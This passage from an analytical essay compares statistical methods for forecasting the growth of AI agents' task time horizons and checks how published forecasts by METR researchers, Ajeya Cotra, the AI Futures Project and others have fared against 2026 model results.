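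Astra's reported horizon of about a work week is well inside both intervals. The random walk's interval is so wide that almost any plausible result would have fallen inside it, so this is only weak evidence for the random walk. The fixed trend's interval is narrower because the method assumes that shocks never last, so its narrowness is not evidence that it forecasts better.

### Correlated steps and noisy measurements

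The doubled errors in Farmer and Lafond's test suggest that shocks come in runs. In their extended version, each step also contains a fraction θ of the previous step's shock. If θ is positive, an unusually good year tends to be followed by another, and over long spans the variance grows by a factor of about

(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it best reproduced the forecast errors. This value makes this factor 1.9 and, in the twenty-step example above, would widen the interval after 720 days from ±3.5 to about ±4.7 doublings. But when they estimated θ from the individual series, they got about 0.25, and they could not determine whether their formula correctly describes the underlying process. Some of the correlation may also come from using yearly averages, which smooth out sudden changes.

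Measurement errors make successive steps negatively correlated, because if METR overestimates one model, the step up to that model is too large and the next step is too small. Independent errors with standard deviation σ raise the variance of a step from K² to K² + 2σ². Someone who ignores the errors will therefore overestimate K and make the forecast interval widen too quickly. They will also start the forecast from the wrong level.

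Lasting shocks cannot be distinguished from measurement error using only the five models up to Opus 4.6. The steps between these models deviate from average growth by about 0.5 doublings, which measurement errors of about 0.4 doublings would produce even without lasting shocks. METR's intervals imply errors of about that size or larger. A random walk cannot explain why the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex are about one doubling apart, because the two models came out on the same day and no time passed for shocks to accumulate. At least some of the scatter must therefore come from measurement or from differences between companies.

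A sensible forecast therefore keeps part of a jump. In a long series with a known growth rate, the best share to keep depends on q = K²/σ²:

share kept = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2.

If lasting shocks are typically 0.3 doublings per step and measurement errors 0.6, the forecaster should carry 39% of the gap between a new measurement and its forecast into later forecasts. If the two sizes are swapped, the share is 83%. The share should be lower for Opus 4.6 than for an ordinary model because its measurement error is unusually large.

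### Rules that forecast well

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) earlier compared six formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, they fall as a power of cumulative production, so progress depends on how much people have made and learned. Goddard's law uses annual production, on the view that economies of scale drive costs down. Two other formulas combine these laws, and the last is Wright's law with a one-year delay.

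Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law did almost as well. Goddard's law was worse at short range, and a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws was worse at long range. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large that they left it out of the final comparison. In both combinations, the extra parameter made forecasts worse, which is a good reason to distrust complex curves fitted to a dozen AI models.

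Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially, and when it does, they predict the same path. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that Wright's law outperformed Moore's only slightly, and that when one was badly wrong, the other was usually badly wrong in the same direction.

For AI, computing power or research effort would take the place of production. As long as those inputs grow steadily, a forecast based on time may do about as well as one based on inputs. The cost data are much less useful for predicting what happens when growth in the inputs slows, because annual production seldom fell much in the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied.

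Nagy and colleagues used fixed trends rather than random walks. Their solar forecast, made with data up to 2009, began with a sharp drop because prices had recently risen above the trend and the forecast returned straight to the line. Industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. Nagy and colleagues considered starting from the last data point but found that their own method gave more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond replied that the fixed-trend forecasts were less accurate on average at short range. Both can be true, since a forecast that starts at the latest value follows real shifts but also follows errors.

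Another option is to start at the latest level but let growth fade. A damped trend multiplies the expected gain by a factor φ below 1 at every step, so the total gain after τ steps is μ(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ). With 0.75 doublings per step and φ = 0.9, a 12-hour horizon grows to about 170 hours after eight steps, compared with 768 without damping, and never exceeds about 1,300 hours.

Damped trends have done well in forecasting competitions, in which researchers test many methods on the same large collection of series. In 1985, Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series from an earlier competition and found that it improved accuracy, especially at long range. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, damped exponential smoothing again did better on average than the undamped version. Recent growth is often partly due to chance, and an undamped forecast projects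 that part forward along with the rest.

This supports some caution about a steep slope fitted to a few recent models, but is weak evidence that AI progress will slow on any particular schedule. Most of the competition series were business and economic figures, usually forecast in their ordinary units. The technology costs are a closer comparison because they improved exponentially, and they improved only slightly more slowly than forecast. Mild damping, such as φ = 0.98 per step, would fit that evidence better than φ = 0.9.

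### From yearly costs to AI releases

METR's series is harder to forecast than a series of yearly costs for several reasons. Models are released at irregular intervals, though the version of the formula in days can handle that. Companies also choose when to release a model, and may wait until they have something impressive to show. If the series contains only models that set a record, the steps can never be negative, so they cannot follow the normal distribution that the formula assumes.

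A doubling of the time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress as horizons get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, so the horizon's growth rate could change even if the underlying abilities improved at a constant rate.

Time horizons are growing much faster than any technology in the cost data improved. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of those technologies, became cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while a horizon that doubles every 120 days grows by a factor of about eight a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit of improvement. Extending that relationship to time horizons would give yearly shocks of about 2.3 doublings, twice the 1.1 estimated from the five models. This extrapolates far beyond the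 cost data, but it is a reason to suspect that the four steps between those models understate how large the shocks can be.

The formula for how errors grow therefore applies to AI time horizons better than the numbers do. The advice to use the longest possible history applies only if the growth rate has stayed roughly constant, and METR's estimates of that rate since 2019 and since 2024 differ by more than a factor of two.

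### A narrow slope and a wide forecast

A confidence interval on the slope covers uncertainty about the average growth rate. A prediction interval for the next model has to cover that uncertainty, the uncertainty in the line's level, and the distance between an individual model and the line. For a fixed trend fitted to N models, the variance of the line's value on date x is

s²(1/N + (x − x̄)²/Sxx),

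and the variance for a new model on that date is s² larger, where s is the typical scatter around the line.

Ninety days after Opus 4.6, the line fitted to five models gives a time horizon of 19 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the line is 9 to 38 hours, and the prediction interval for a model released that day is 7 to 51. With twenty evenly spaced models and the same scatter, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.3 doublings, but the prediction interval would still be ±0.7 because individual models would still vary around the line.

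When a short series is projected far ahead, the two intervals have nearly the same width. Two years after Opus 4.6, they are ±3.2 and ±3.3 doublings, because uncertainty about the slope outweighs all other sources. A random-walk model adds uncertainty from accumulated shocks.

The further a trend is projected, the more an error in its growth rate matters compared with an error in its level. Kwa and colleagues noted that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which at their doubling time of 207 days shifts a forecast date by about 1.9 years, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling. The ends of their interval for the doubling time, 166 and 240 days, give forecast dates 16 months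 apart for a target 6.5 doublings away and four years apart for a target 20 doublings away.

If only the human times are wrong, the level of the trend remains the larger source of error until the projection is long. ErnestScribbler found that such errors could shift the level by 1.2 doublings but change the doubling time by less than 10%, so the error from the doubling time becomes as large as the error from the level only after about 12 doublings. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, 12 doublings would lead to tasks that take about 80 working years.

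In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast of when AI would reach a time horizon of 167 hours by varying the data 10,000 times for each source of noise, including the choice of tasks, runs and models. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide. It measures uncertainty about when the fitted line crosses 167 hours, but excludes lasting shocks after the last model. If those shocks amount to half a doubling per year, the interval widens to about 2.4 years. At 1.1 doublings per year, the figure from the five-model example, it widens to about 3.7 years. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, neither of which the interval includes.

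## How forecasts from the time-horizon trend have fared

Almost no published forecasts based on the time-horizon trend had reached their target dates by late November 2026, but they can be checked provisionally against the latest frontier estimate. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is one work week, again taken as 40 hours. This estimate is too rough for a miss of half a doubling to mean much, but some forecasts missed by far more.

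### The 2025 extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues extended their long-run trend line, in which the time horizon doubles every 207 days, to a horizon of 167 hours and got a central date of mid-2029. The newest model in their data was o3. The same line, traced back from July 2029, gives a horizon of 5.3 hours for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Astra's reported horizon is 2.9 doublings higher.

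Most of that gap comes from the line's slow growth rate, though the exact share depends on which model one counts from. The line gives 49 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and 58 minutes for o3, which has a horizon of 121. If one counts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the line started 0.3 doublings too low, and its slow growth accounts for the other 2.6. If one counts from o3, the split is 1.1 and 1.9.

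Kwa and colleagues' faster trend, with a doubling time of 143 days, reaches a horizon of 167 hours around 2027. That implies a horizon between 16 and 93 hours at Astra's release, depending on whether "around 2027" means the start or the end of the year. The faster trend has therefore done better than the slower one, which they trusted more. Their caution was still reasonable, because seven models were too few to show which trend to prefer, and they published both dates.

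If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days from 40 hours, it will reach 167 hours in April 2027. That would be more than two years earlier than the mid-2029 forecast and well outside its 80% interval, which spanned about two years.

### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. As she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

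Cotra's median forecast in January implies a doubling time of 174 days, counted from the release of Opus 4.5, and her 80th percentile implies 132 days. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published TH1.1, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Cotra had given growth faster than that only a one-in-five chance. Her forecast started from the measured time horizon, so if it turns out too low, the main reason will be that growth was faster than she expected.

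Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra's median path gives 6.4 hours for its release date, so the model was 0.9 doublings above the path. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

She gave more weight to the individual results than to the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. Of the suite's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

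If she had kept her old growth rate and restarted it from Opus 4.6, her forecast would have been about 45 hours. Reaching 100 hours from the same starting point requires a doubling time of 108 days. She therefore treated the new model as evidence of both a higher level and faster growth. The table extends each forecast to Astra's release date.

| Forecast | Made | Newest model then | Implied doubling time | Horizon on 3 September 2026 | Distance from 40 hours, in doublings |
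|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, trend since 2019 | 2025 | o3 | 207 days | 5 hours | −2.9 |
| Cotra, median | January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 174 days | 15 hours | −1.4 |
| Cotra, 80th percentile | January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 132 days | 21 hours | −0.9 |
| Cotra's January pace, restarted from Opus 4.6 | – | Opus 4.6 | 174 days | 28 hours | −0.5 |
| Cotra, revised | weeks later | Opus 4.6 | 108 days | 46 hours | +0.2 |

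Her revised forecast is the closest so far. If the horizon doubled every 110 days, it would be about 85 hours on 31 December. That is slightly below the 100 hours in her revised forecast and three and a half times her January median.

Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might soon rise faster even if AI progress did not speed up. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among people, but a month-long project splits fairly well, and teams nearly always split projects that take years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to one another, they might manage projects of almost any length. She expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

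One of her colleagues therefore suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this has been close to the time one person needs. For longer tasks the two measures may diverge quickly, in which case a model's position far above the old trend line could partly reflect the choice of unit.

### A staff poll and two panels

In an informal poll, METR staff put the chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 at 68%. This is the only forecast here that has effectively resolved, and it came true. METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Astra's is reported to be a work week. The staff look a bit cautious in hindsight, because even at the old pace of 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 16 hours by mid-November.

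The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked its panels about the 80% horizon. Their medians for the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours, and the record had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Naam's figure of about four hours for Mythos Preview would put it above both medians. If the 80% horizon doubled every 120 days from 3 hours 6 minutes, it would be about 12 hours by the end of the year, nearly two doublings above the panels' medians. Because the medians are for a single date, it is unclear whether the panels expected slower growth or started from a lower level.

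### Three revisions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group lists its reasons whenever it changes the forecast date, so readers can see how individual models affect the forecast.

| Update | Doubling time of the horizon | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
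|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | 5.5 months | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| 2 April | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | TH1.1, three new models, a lower requirement |
| 16 August | now one of three methods | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding speed-up and revenue added as methods |
| 10 November | – | 2027, for a more advanced system | 2027, for a more advanced system | METR's report on Anthropic |

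In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened the doubling time after adding Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to the data. They did so because TH1.1 showed a faster trend, the new models continued the fast growth since 2024, and they had done further analysis. They thought Opus 4.6 fitted the trend. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed to the April change.

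Opus 4.6 also led Kokotajlo to lower the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because the model impressed him. As a rough calculation, suppose the 80% horizon grows exponentially from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes, and a year is 2,000 working hours. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months then brings the date forward by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's full forecasting model includes other factors, and his date moved by only about a year and a half in total. But perhaps a quarter of the change came from one AI model's effect on the requirement, which no refitted trend line would show.

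By August, the group had become less happy with basing its forecasts on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how far the trend would bend upwards, which can change the forecast dates a lot. The group preferred a new method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

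Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 at present, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend in capabilities, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With the other two values unchanged, a doubling time of two months gives a forecast of spring 2027 and 3.5 months gives November 2027, so treating this one model as an outlier moved the forecast back by about half a year.

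Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because he deferred to colleagues who had the impression that uplift grew more slowly. The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder.

The largest revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather give up all its human researchers than the AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Many things influenced the revision, but METR's investigation of Anthropic was the biggest single influence.

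From that investigation they estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress due to AI itself. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. The remaining futures had a median of February 2027. To make growth between the two dates less abrupt, they also tried requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which made the forecasts slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

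When a result has a 4% probability under a forecasting model, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. The filtering step assumes the model is wrong. METR allowed for an overall speed-up of only 1.3, and outsiders cannot test the unreleased AI models behind its estimate. The group's previous forecast was probably too slow, but moving it by several years in three months puts a lot of weight on one report. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who is alarmed herself, as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

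The blogger thezvi objected to the size of the revision, arguing in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made much of it months earlier. He asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists others who had underestimated the speed-up. METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given a factor of at least 1.5.

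### Grading *AI 2027*

The same group has scored its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of actual change with the scenario's. If a change takes 18 months instead of the scenario's 12, it has happened at about 67% of the scenario's pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they revised this to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

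The predictions were wrong in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade for Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging over categories.

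How accurate the time-horizon forecast was depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which the group had drawn wrongly. Critics in 2025 were looking at the published curve. In a discussion on tdko's page, the user β-redex doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon, as the curve required. β-redex was right, but because of the drawing error, this was weaker evidence against faster-than-exponential growth in general than it seemed.

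At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. By November they expected much earlier dates, so the grade was not a stable guide to timing either.

### Success rates on real research tasks

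A forecast that correctly predicts METR's chart can still be wrong about what people can use AI for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, has the best public data on this. The estimated success rate of AI agents on the company's internal research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

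Success rates vary a lot with the kind of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing software to run finished models. A task can also count as a success even if a person helped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers OpenAI's earlier report, from September, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

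METR's formula can turn these rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below assumes typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, and either lets the steepness of the success curve change between March and October or keeps it the same.

| | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | Doubling time at 50% | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness may change | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
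| Same steepness | 37 minutes | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |

On real research tasks, the 50% time horizon grew at about METR's reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or somewhat slower. The 80% horizon either hardly moved or grew just as fast, depending on the assumption. Data from two groups of long tasks are not enough to tell which is right, because the agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people a few minutes.

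### Naam's argument and the evidence against it

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* focuses on the 80% level. At that level, the horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times those he finds in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high by the same standard. He blames the choice of benchmark tasks, which favours clear-cut work that a computer can mark over the messier work that researchers do.

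A 33-fold gap between the charted time horizons and those on real work is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every 120 days, horizons on real work would lag the chart by about 20 months but grow just as fast. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in the human times is far too small to explain the gap.

Differences in whose time is counted could explain much more of the gap. The contractors in METR's test took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's researchers estimate how long they would need themselves, dividing the 33-fold gap by those factors reduces it to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges an expert advantage of up to tenfold and rightly points out that his gap is larger, but a good part of it may still reflect two different definitions of human time.

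Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* does not respond to Naam, but it describes a much smaller gap. It estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is two or three times shorter than METR's, with no sign that the gap is growing fast. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it finds a horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and it describes an earlier expectation of only a factor of 4 as a clear forecasting error. By these figures, the horizon on easily checked work is at least 40 times the horizon on ordinary internal work.

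Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, matters more for forecasts because it concerns the growth rate. It rests on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. But the 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to ability. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With October's shallower curve, that alone would make the measured 80% horizon almost three times shorter. Naam adjusts for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and says other adjustments would hardly change his conclusions. The success rates on longer tasks still fit a trend not much slower than METR's, so four months of slow growth at 80% are weak evidence that performance on real work is falling further behind.

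His argument about the kinds of work that benchmarks leave out is stronger. Newsroom America cites the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks and welcomed the tests. Forecasters who predict automated research directly from a time horizon are relying on a link that nobody has measured well.

### How much a few outcomes can show

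The METR staff poll is the only forecast here with a clear result, and one correct answer is almost no evidence of calibration. It would take about 18 resolved, independent questions to distinguish forecasters whose 68% predictions come true 68% of the time from those whose predictions come true 90% of the time. Cotra's January forecast is also weak evidence, because an outcome above her 80th percentile should happen one time in five even if she is perfectly calibrated.

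The forecasts aren't independent either. The same few Claude and GPT models exceeded the 2025 trend line, Cotra's January median and probably the panels' medians, so these three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If the fast growth had a single cause, such as a temporary boost from new training methods, forecasters who had assumed slow growth would all have missed for the same reason.

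Opus 4.6 is the best available test of updating on one model, because Cotra's forecasts from before and after it are both on record. Assuming a typical scatter of 0.6 doublings around the trend, Astra's reported horizon is about 15 times as likely under her revised forecast as under her January median. But it is only 1.4 times as likely under her revised forecast as under one that starts from Opus 4.6's horizon and keeps the January growth rate. She was right to raise her forecast, but the outcome so far is only weak evidence about whether the trend shifted to a higher level or started growing faster.

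She could have forecast almost as well without Opus 4.6 if she had started from the more recent trend. The 120-day line through the four models up to Opus 4.5 gives 30 hours for Astra's release date, and her revised forecast beats that line by only about 1.2 to 1. Most of the error in her January median came from using the growth rate since 2019.
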